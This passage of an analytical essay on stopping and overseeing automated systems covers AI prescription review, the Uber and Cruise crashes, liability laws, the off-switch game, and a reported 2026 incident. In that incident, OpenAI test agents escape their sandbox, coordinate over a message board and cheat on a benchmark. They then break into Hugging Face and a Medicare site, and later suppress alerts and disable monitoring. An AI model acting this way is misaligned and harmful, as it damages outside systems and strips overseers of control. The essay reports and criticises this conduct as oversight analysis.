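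Clinicians, like the soldiers who supervised Patriot, sometimes trust a machine too much. Finlayson and colleagues cite research in which radiologists who relied too heavily on software for reading mammograms became worse at detecting disease. In other experiments, clinicians made less accurate diagnoses when researchers gave them deliberately wrong advice. Most of these experiments use stored images or written cases, so they may exaggerate the problem because the clinicians can't examine the patient or ask a colleague. But a doctor who approves prescription renewals from a screen works under much the same limits.

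The reviewers in Utah also judged each renewal on the information that the software had gathered. If a patient doesn't mention that her kidneys have begun to fail, the software may recommend another 90 days of a drug that is now dangerous for her. The doctor may agree, and the two decisions will count as a match. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered requiring access to patients' existing health records as a condition of the pilot. This would give reviewers a second source of information, though records can be out of date too.

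High agreement is therefore weak evidence of safety, as the American College of Physicians argued in a letter to the licensing board's chair in June. If nearly all the recommended renewals are safe, a doctor who approves them all without reading them will nearly always be right, as was a Therac-25 operator who always resumed treatment. The state could learn more by slipping known errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

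Doctors can also overrule software too often. Wong and colleagues estimated that, with the updated sepsis model, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within 12 hours. A doctor who dismissed every alert would be right more than 95% of the time but would miss every case the model had correctly flagged. Telling doctors to trust the software less would make this worse. They need a quick way to tell true alerts from false ones, such as a bedside check by a nurse.

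Whether a doctor is to blame for approving a dangerous prescription renewal depends on what her screen showed and how much time she had, as with the commander who could abort an attack. If the software's questions left out the one that would have revealed the danger, the company that designed them is more to blame than she is.

Utah has since expanded its program, adding more pilots and outside evaluators in October, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). One new pilot lets an app from Nolla Health write first prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), a doctor reviews prescriptions beforehand for the first 100 patients, reviews them weekly after the fact for the next 400, and then checks at least 10% once a month.

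Late review is easier to defend here than for heart drugs, because the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. But each prescription has a clinician's name on it even though software writes it. If a patient has a severe reaction before the weekly review, that clinician will have had no chance to overrule the prescription.

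## Driverless cars: who answered for the harm, and the laws that followed

The supervisor of a self-driving test car can intervene more easily than a clinician who reviews prescriptions a week late, because she sits at the wheel and regains control as soon as she brakes or steers. Uber was relying on such a supervisor on 18 March 2018, when one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The supervisor pleaded guilty five years later, but prosecutors never charged Uber.

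### The last six seconds in Tempe

Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software, and it had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents but does not assign blame, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. The times below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

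| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What the car and the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Not yet detected | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | The car is travelling at 71 km/h |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | No change |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | By turns a vehicle and an unknown object, either standing still or moving along the next lane | No change |
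| 2.6 | A bicycle, standing still and then moving along the next lane | No change |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | It is too late to steer around her, and the software holds off braking for one second |
| 1 | No change | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | No change | An alarm sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |
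| 0.02 | No change | Vasquez turns the wheel |
| 0 | | The car hits Herzberg at 63 km/h |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected Herzberg when she was more than 100 metres away, but the software failed to predict what she would do. It forecast an object's path from the object's type and previous positions, but discarded those positions each time it reclassified the object. It therefore failed to detect that she was crossing the road, which a person could have seen by watching her for two seconds. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians who mean to cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

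Uber added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not signal to the operator that the delay had begun.

Removing the delay would probably not have prevented the death. Uber capped the car's braking at 7 metres per second squared and the rate at which braking could increase at 5 metres per second cubed. The car therefore needed 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, and it had only 1.2. By a rough calculation, braking at once within these limits would have reduced the impact speed from 63 km/h to between 50 and 55. The software was also designed not to brake hard if doing so could not prevent the collision completely.

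Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking system while Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the car had no way to prioritize conflicting braking commands. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so they may overstate how well the system works, but a British research centre got similar results on a test track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. After the crash, Uber made changes that it could presumably have made before. It changed its radar frequency, worked with Volvo on which system's braking commands took priority, and left Volvo's system on.

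Most of the conditions for a useful stop were met. Vasquez was entitled to stop the car, the brakes worked, and stopping on that road would have done little harm. But she didn't notice the danger in time. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash.

### Whether the brake pedal made her responsible

Vasquez had spent about a third of the drive looking down towards the centre console, and had looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Streaming service records show that her account was playing a television programme throughout. According to Newsday (2023), her lawyers said the programme was playing on a phone on the passenger seat, and that she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone.

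The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the attorney for another county. Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but gave no reasons. By then, Uber had settled with Herzberg's family and ended its tests in Arizona (Meyer, 2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

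The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. This is a strong argument because she met both the control condition and the knowledge condition. She could have stopped the car, and anyone in her position should have known that looking at a phone could mean missing a pedestrian. The power to stop the car came with a duty to watch for reasons to use it, and she is to blame for neglecting that duty.

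But Uber's managers had control and knowledge too. In the autumn of 2017 they cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let them run more cars. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, used two (Fortune, 2019). A camera in each Uber car filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Even so, in less than a year they had caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones, so they knew it happened. The company had no safety division and no formal safety plan.

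Uber should also have known from decades of research that its operators would struggle to stay alert, as Hawley had predicted for people who supervise self-driving cars. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. Her lawyer told the court that with only one person in the car, such a crash was bound to happen eventually.

Suppose that Vasquez had looked down for three seconds to record a stopped school bus on the car's tablet, as Uber asked its operators to do. Herzberg might have died in the same way. Vasquez would have been hard to blame, but Uber's decisions would have been just as bad. The managers' blame for relying on one unsupervised person therefore doesn't depend on how much Vasquez deserves for watching her phone.

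It was fair to hold Vasquez responsible, but it seems unfair that she was the only one to face a criminal court. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) used similar accidents to introduce the term in its title. Vasquez only partly fits that term because she broke a rule she could have followed. Uber paid Herzberg's family, but a company can settle a claim without establishing who did wrong. Without Polk's reasons, outsiders can't tell whether she thought the evidence was too weak or thought the criminal law did not cover what Uber had done.

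### The Cruise car that stopped and then drove on

By 2023, Cruise was running driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October, a woman was crossing a street against the signal when oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver hit her at about 35 km/h and fled, and the impact threw her in front of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her at about 30 km/h, ran over her with a front wheel, and stopped less than two seconds after hitting her.

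About a twentieth of a second later, the robotaxi drove on. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened from reports by investigators Cruise hired. The software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so it followed its safety routine of pulling over to reach a "minimal risk condition". Engineers use this term to mean only a stable stop intended to make a crash less likely.

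The car dragged the woman about six metres at up to 12 km/h. It might have dragged her up to 30 metres, but her body made a wheel slip, and the car stopped because its software treated the slip as a problem with the car's movement. Staff at a remote centre in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds, but by then it was already pulling over. The woman survived with serious injuries.

Cruise's technical investigators concluded that the car could not have predicted the accident, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, interprets the same technical evidence less favorably. Almost five seconds before the impact, the software's forecasts for the woman and the other car were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility. The robotaxi would have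 avoided her even if it had braked only when she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact.

Nobody could have forecast exactly where the woman would land, but the software didn't need that forecast to slow down for someone stranded in traffic a few feet away.

### Why a halt needs a prediction

Stopping a car involves a choice, because it can stop in several ways and the safest depends on what will happen next. A car that stops in its lane may be hit from behind or hold up a fire engine. San Francisco officials had already complained that Cruise cars got in the way of emergency crews. Pulling over is therefore sensible after a minor bump, but disastrous if someone is under the car.

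Let *q* be the probability that someone is under the car, *D* the harm that moving would do in that case, and *B* the average harm of waiting in the lane if nobody is there. Pulling over does less harm on average only if

*qD* < (1 − *q*)*B*

If *D* is 200 times *B* (an invented figure), the car should stay where it is whenever *q* is above 1/201, or about 0.5%. The Cruise car recognised a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before it hit something in front of it, then lost track of her. The probability that she was underneath the car was clearly much higher than 0.5%.

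The car therefore failed the fourth condition, that the stopped state is no worse than running, in an unusual way. It had stopped, which was better than driving on, but then moved again because its software wrongly predicted that another stopping place would be safer. Its final position was also harmful, because a tyre was resting on the woman's leg.

Koopman argues that after such a collision the car should not have moved without permission from the remote staff. Waiting for permission would delay the car after every minor bump, but a few minutes' delay is usually worth accepting to avoid dragging someone. In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, the cars might try to pull over after a collision when they should stay where they were.

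### How California stopped the fleet

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could stop Cruise's whole driverless fleet in the state by suspending its permit. It did so on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. One reason was that Cruise had not told officials about the dragging when they met on 3 October. The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another agency.

Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company's meetings with officials that day (Cruise, 2024). Cruise's representatives had meant to show officials a video of the whole event and let it "speak for itself", but poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. Nobody from Cruise told the DMV what the video showed. Company leaders were preoccupied with correcting reports that their car, not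 the human driver's, had caused the accident.

Like an operator, a regulator must notice a danger before it can use its power to stop the cars, and it usually learns of the danger from the company it may have to stop. While the DMV lacked a full account, other cars with the same fault could stay on the road. Stopping the fleet was relatively safe because passengers could travel another way, whereas someone whose insulin pump is recalled may have no safe substitute.

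The consequences at Cruise affected much more senior people than they had at Uber. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned and the company dismissed nine executives and later laid off 24% of its staff. One reason was Cruise's concealment, or at least its silence. Another may be that the car had no driver to blame.

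### The European Union's law on defective products

Both companies' cases depended largely on what particular people did wrong. Lawmakers have also tried to settle who pays when nobody has obviously done anything wrong. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), or Product Liability Directive, makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The new rules cover products that reach the market after that date, while rules based on a 1985 directive still cover older ones.

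The directive explicitly treats software as a product, and it counts the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer (DataGuidance, *EU*, 2024). A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider the effect of any ability it has to keep learning after sale. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes.

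This is close to the opposite of Matthias's conclusion about his learning lifts, though it concerns liability rather than blame. The executive in his example would still get no compensation for the missed meeting, because the directive covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, but not a lost business opportunity.

A victim normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. This is difficult if the evidence is inside a neural network, so the directive eases the burden in three ways:

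- If the victim has a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.

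The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time. That time includes any period after the sale when the manufacturer still controlled the product, for example by sending software updates. Member states may remove this defence, within limits, so the same accident could have different results in different countries.

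### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies when someone sues a person or company that developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. The defendant may not argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

In civil cases, this rules out the excuse that the machine made its own choice, which is much like the excuse Sparrow gave the programmer of his imaginary bomber. But AB 316 doesn't make anyone liable. A defendant may still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault.

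### One unforeseeable accident under both laws

A hypothetical driverless delivery van keeps learning after it is sold. Over a winter, it learns that scattered, flickering laser reflections near the ground come from street-grate steam, which it can safely drive through. One night, a runner walking home from a race in a foil blanket trips and falls in the road. The foil scatters the van's laser beams, and the van classifies her as steam and drives into her, breaking both her legs. No engineer had thought of this confusion, and no test or published research had revealed it.

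If this happens in Lyon after the directive takes effect, she can sue the manufacturer without showing that anyone was careless. Driving over a person lying in the road is arguably an obvious malfunction, so the court may presume that the van was defective. She can also ask for the van's data.

The manufacturer would then argue that the defect was undiscoverable. The success of this defence may depend on how the court describes the defect. If the defect is that the van mistakes foil blankets for steam, perhaps nobody could have discovered it before the accident. But if it is that the van can teach itself to ignore objects in the road without anyone checking what it has learned, engineers have known about that kind of danger for years.

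The broader description seems better, because the manufacturer chose to let the van learn in this way and could have required a check. The preamble's passage on unexpected behaviour also supports it. But courts have not yet decided such a case under the directive, and a judge might prefer the narrower description.

If another company had published a warning about foil blankets six months before the accident, and the manufacturer was still updating the van, it could no longer claim that the defect was undiscoverable.

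If the defence succeeds, the runner gets nothing from the manufacturer under the directive. Supporters of the defence argue that companies can't insure against dangers nobody knows about, and may not develop useful products if they are liable for them. But while the manufacturer's ignorance is a good reason not to blame it, it is a weaker reason to make the runner bear the loss. A manufacturer that has sold 50,000 vans could cover a payment of €100,000 by adding €2 to the price of each, while the runner may be unable to afford the loss at all.

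If the accident had happened in Sacramento instead, the runner could sue the manufacturer and the delivery company for negligence. AB 316 would prevent both from arguing that they aren't liable because the van taught itself. But she would still have to show that one of them failed to take reasonable care, and both would reply that reasonable care could not have prevented an accident nobody could foresee. If the jury agreed, her negligence claim would fail.

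She could also bring a product liability claim against the manufacturer, because California courts have long held manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence. She might win, though lawyers would again argue over how to describe the defect. AB 316 would also prevent the manufacturer from using autonomy as an excuse in this claim, but her right to compensation would come from the older law.

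The responsibility gap that philosophers describe may remain even if the runner is compensated, because these laws only make compensation depend less on blame. The maker of the eye-disease system did the same voluntarily when it accepted liability for wrong diagnoses.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company must take responsibility for how a self-driving car drives before the government authorises the car for use without human monitoring. The Act calls this company the "authorised self-driving entity". The car must also be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver.

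The person in the driver's seat, or "user-in-charge", can't then be prosecuted for most offences that arise from how the car drives itself. If the car runs a red light while she is reading, the authorities can fine the company or withdraw its authorisation. She remains responsible for duties such as insuring the car and making sure children wear seat belts.

The car may prompt her to take over, but the Act requires it to give her enough time, so in effect a company can't shift the blame to her by handing over control just before a crash. If she ignores the prompt, she can be held responsible for what happens once that time has passed.

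Vasquez would not have had this protection, because Uber's test car needed constant monitoring. A safety driver who watched television in a similar British trial could still be prosecuted. Prosecuting her is reasonable as long as she has a fair chance of doing the job. The Act doesn't settle how many hours a person can watch a nearly reliable car before losing that chance.

The Act also addresses the kind of withholding of information that delayed action against Cruise. It can be a crime for a company to give the authorities false safety information or to withhold information it should have given, and the penalties are heavier if the matter leads to a death or serious injury. An earlier British law, from 2018, makes the car's insurer pay victims first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault, so an injured pedestrian doesn't have to analyse the software before she can pay for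 her treatment.

Much of the 2024 Act still depends on detailed regulations. The government plans to start the full system in the second half of 2027.

### The stop required by the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run essential services, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Where appropriate, the people overseeing a system must be able to use a stop button or a similar procedure to halt it in a safe state.

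The Cruise car's pullover shows why the requirement of a safe state matters.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. These provisions help overseers notice danger in time, which a stop button can't do. But being aware of over-reliance doesn't prevent it. Vasquez looked away despite three weeks of training that included practice with mock pedestrians.

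Article 14 has little direct effect on driverless cars. The Act leaves their technical requirements mainly to the EU's separate rules for approving vehicles, although the European Commission has to take the article into account when it writes new ones. Where the article applies, a breach could help a victim claim compensation under the Product Liability Directive. If a maker left out a way to stop the machine that the law required to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court would presume the product was defective.

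None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law has delayed them until 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems used on their own and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same surveillance drone to a police force and an army, the police version may have to meet Article 14, but the army's use is exempt. The AI Act would therefore not stop a European army from buying an air defence system that gives its crew no workable way to halt a launch. The law of war would still apply to how the army used the system.

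## AI agents: what an off switch is worth, and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

An AI agent is a program, usually based on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps, such as searching the web and running code. It might plan to keep itself running, which none of the pumps, cars and missile batteries described so far could do. If switching it off would prevent it from finishing its task, disabling the switch may be a useful step towards its goal.

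The agent doesn't need to fear death to resist being switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* quotes Stuart Russell's line, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Russell and his three co-authors wanted to know how to build a machine that wouldn't disable its off switch.

### The off-switch game

Their game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot is considering an act that would be worth *U* to the human, where *U* is negative if the act would harm her. She knows *U*, but the robot doesn't. The robot can act at once without consulting her, or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also tell her what it plans to do and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

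Let E[*U*] be the average of the possible values of *U*, weighted by their probabilities. If the robot doesn't wait, the best it can do is choose between acting and switching itself off, which is worth

max(E[*U*], 0)

If it waits for a human who never makes mistakes, she allows only the acts that are good for her. Waiting is then worth

E[max(*U*, 0)]

This is never less than the first amount, and it is more whenever the act could turn out either good or bad.

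Suppose *U* is +10 with probability 0.9 and −100 with probability 0.1. Acting without asking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 on average, so a robot that can't ask should switch itself off, which is worth 0. With a perfect overseer, who allows the action when *U* is +10 and switches the robot off when *U* is −100, waiting for the overseer's decision is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 on average.

A robot that aims only to do what is best for the human therefore has a reason to keep its switch working. If she lets the act go ahead, it must be good for her, and if she stops it, stopping is best for her. This holds even if the robot is almost sure that the act is good. But it doesn't apply to a random power cut, which carries no information about what she wants. If she decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth −0.5 in this example, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

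### What an imperfect switch is worth

The same calculation can help an owner decide whether to run a machine. Real overseers miss some dangers, and a stop may come late or cause harm itself. The table below starts with a perfect overseer, and each later row adds one fault to the row above it.

| Overseer and switch | Calculation | Average worth of running |
|---|---|---|
| No switch | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 | −1 |
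| Perfect overseer | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
| She misses 20% of the bad acts | 9 − 0.02 × 100 | 7 |
| Half the harm comes before each stop | 7 − 0.08 × 50 | 3 |
| Each of these stops also costs 60 | 3 − 0.08 × 60 | −1.8 |

These faults correspond to failures of the conditions for a useful stop. In the last row, the machine with a switch is worth less than the machine without one. When the overseer presses the switch, she prevents only the 50 of harm still to come and loses 60 by doing so. She would do better to let the act finish, so the switch is worth nothing and the owner should not start the machine.

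If each stop meant a loss of 40, the overseer would still be right to press the switch, because she would prevent 50 of harm. But running the machine would be worth −0.2 on average. For any loss between 37.5 and 50, the switch is worth pressing once something goes wrong, but having it doesn't make the machine worth starting.

The table also leaves out good acts that the overseer stops by mistake. If she stopped 20% of them, the average worth would fall by another 1.8.

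### Why a robot might refuse the switch

*The Off-Switch Game* considers overseers who make mistakes. In its example, a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. The paper then analyses a human who errs mainly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions typically unrealistic, and works out what the robot will do for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. The robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Designers can use this result to work out when a robot will accept the switch, but they still have to find out how often its overseers are wrong.

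Overconfident robots are a more serious problem, because they most need an off switch and have the least reason to accept one. Suppose the chance of disaster is 10%, as in the example, but the robot estimates it at 0.1%. It then values acting immediately at 9.89 and waiting for a perfect overseer at 9.99. If the overseer wrongly stops just 2% of good acts, the value of waiting drops to about 9.79, and the robot will prefer to disable the switch. A robot with the right estimate would value waiting for the same overseer at 8.82 and switching itself off at 0, so it would still wait.

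A human who always decides rationally may still lack information that the machine has. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a user wants an assistant program to delete some files. She knows whether her computer has an old or a new operating system, while the program has information about which system its code was written for. They can't share this information, and running new code on an old system crashes it, which counts as a loss of 5.

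Suppose, using invented figures, that new code is worth 5 on a new system, while old code is worth 3 on an old system and −1 on a new one. All four combinations of code and system are equally likely. If the program always asks before running code, the user should refuse when she has the old system and agree when she has the new one, for an average value of 1. If it asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, the average rises to 1.75, because she now knows what kind of code it is asking about. The program can therefore serve her better by sometimes not asking. But if it could tell her which code it had, asking every time would be worth 2, so the remedy here is to give the overseer better information.

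The argument also assumes that the robot is trying to benefit the human and expects to learn from her decision. A robot that only maximizes a score has no such reason to wait for her decision, and one that doesn't expect to learn from it will treat the switch as an obstacle. Engineers can't assume that an agent will have these attitudes merely because they would be rational for the robot in the game.

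### The attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had relaxed their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to work without internet access, and most of them alone. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got online anyway, exchanged messages on an improvised message board and searched other organisations' systems for the answers to the test. From 11 to 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

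About 700 agents took part. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that investigators later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from 9 to 13 July. According to Hugging Face, the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed connected with this test or a similar one.

The agents were unsure how to get a good score. Most already had the correct answers by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they believed the scoring would also check how they had found the answers. It did not, so continuing the attack gained them nothing. Their doubt gave them a reason to persist, whereas the robot in the game has a reason to consult people and accept its off switch because it is unsure what is good for them.

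One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on as though it had permission. Like the robot in the game, it had waited for approval, but it accepted that approval from another machine. Some other agents refused to take part, and someone who read only those agents' messages might have concluded that the model was safe.

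OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI has since begun rewarding models for recognising an impossible task and stopping. Stopping this way is useful because no person has to notice a problem, but it works only if the agent recognises that it should give up.

### Who noticed, and who could stop the agents

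Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Thomas Wolf, one of its founders, said at a conference in Helsinki in November that its security team had seen many simultaneous attempts, some of them clumsy. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports that their number and pattern suggested this was not an ordinary human attack.

Hugging Face stopped the activity on its own systems and disclosed the attack on 16 July. It could shut the agents out but couldn't switch them off, because they were running on OpenAI's computers. From 13 to 19 July, the agents turned to OpenAI's internal network and eventually gained full control of a cluster of research machines. OpenAI could have switched them off, but it hadn't noticed the danger.

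OpenAI began stopping the tests after an alert on 19 July, and the next day it connected its agents with the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some compromised credentials and learned they had already been revoked. OpenAI publicly admitted its part on 21 July. OpenAI (2026) later added that it had deactivated the research model mainly responsible and restricted access to it.

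OpenAI could have found out much earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and others reaching the internet. On 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed an internal service, the security team began repairs, but the people leading the response did not know about the message board. The tests later resumed. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* notes that the company blamed a failure of alignment (the agents pursued the wrong aims) as much as a failure of security.

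Wiener warned that people may not realize they should turn a machine off until it is too late. In this case, some of OpenAI's staff knew enough to be worried, but the information did not reach the people who could have stopped the tests for good.

OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous behaviour, but it did not run this software on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved the monitoring with hindsight. The decision to leave the monitor off is still hard to defend. OpenAI had a reason to relax the model's refusals, since a model that refuses to attack anything can't show how well it attacks, but it had no similar reason to go without monitoring.

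The refusals also hindered Hugging Face. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety restrictions blocked their requests, and the staff had to switch to an open model that they could adapt and run themselves. A refusal is a kind of automatic stop, and in this case it blocked the defenders because the models could not distinguish them from attackers.

### Pausing tests and training

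Under a rule OpenAI introduced after the attack, staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts about it is false. The Therac-25's operators did the opposite, resuming treatment unless they had a reason not to. OpenAI's rule is sensible because pausing a test usually loses the company little and harms no one outside it. But a group of agents can do a lot in half an hour. At the average rate Hugging Face's investigators found, these agents would have taken more than 70 actions in that time.

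OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, on its latest models intended for release. It had found that one training run behind the research model increasingly rewarded complicated cheating. The pause could keep OpenAI from producing more models with the same habits, whereas switching off the agents in July had ended only one attack. On 26 August, OpenAI said some research was slowly resuming under stricter controls, but its largest planned training run was still on hold. Meanwhile, it was training and testing models on a smaller scale to check its safeguards and gather more evidence that the models were pursuing the right aims.

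A pause of this kind easily meets the condition that the stopped state is no worse than running, because nobody depends on an unfinished model the way a patient depends on an insulin pump. Its weakness is that the company deciding when to resume is also the one that loses by waiting. OpenAI acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research. If its rivals carry on, its motive to decide that the problem is fixed grows with each extra week.

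A pause also helps only if people use it to correct the right fault. On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, another agent allegedly escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. California's attorney general says that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that the run did not stop automatically and continued for two more hours before people intervened. If that is true, detection was no longer the main problem. OpenAI then announced a broader pause covering other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models.

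OpenAI says it is working towards fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. That would remove the delay while people decide, but it depends on monitoring that the agents do not tamper with. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

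### Who has to answer

OpenAI can deactivate an agent, but a court can't usefully punish one. Gervais argues in *Towards an effective transnational regulation of AI* (2021) that the law can control machines only by regulating the people who make and use them. He calls kill switches necessary but far from sufficient.

Nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted the attack, and it may be hard to find one person who met both the control condition and the knowledge condition. The team that saw the signs in May may not have been able to stop the tests, and the people who dealt with the July crash didn't understand what had caused it. But that is a poor excuse for the company, which decided how its teams shared information and was running agents it had selected for their skill at breaking into software. Once it knew they could reach the internet, it didn't need to predict which company they would attack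 to be responsible.

Outsiders have only a partial view of what each team knew. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May. OpenAI's own report acknowledges those signs, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from it that the company missed several and failed to act on them.

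In early August, 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued a subpoena in October and sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, Bonta claims that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law by misleading the public about its safety and letting agents enter other people's systems without permission. He also claims that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms a whole community.

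According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 cases. These were not 80 successful attacks, and no court has yet tested the claims. If the figure is right, it would be difficult to call the next loss of control unforeseeable.

Bonta called the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that it had investigated openly and strengthened its safeguards, and that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. That last point may be a fair complaint about Bonta's choice of whom to sue, but it is a weak defence against blame, because if every laboratory knew of the problem, OpenAI should have known of it too. If California's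 AB 316 applies to the case, OpenAI also could not simply plead that the agents acted by themselves.

The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI organisations named in the suit, they would owe $400,000, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. A court might count far more violations. Bonta has also asked for an order that would make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost it much more.

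### The Medicare portal

Another incident in California's complaint took place in Australia, three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics website for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some data that was not public. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records or other personal information.

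Prime Minister Anthony Albanese acknowledged that the harm was minor, but the news took 92 days to reach his office. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November. OpenAI reviewed billions of test and training runs and had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. It then waited 29 days before telling the Australian government.

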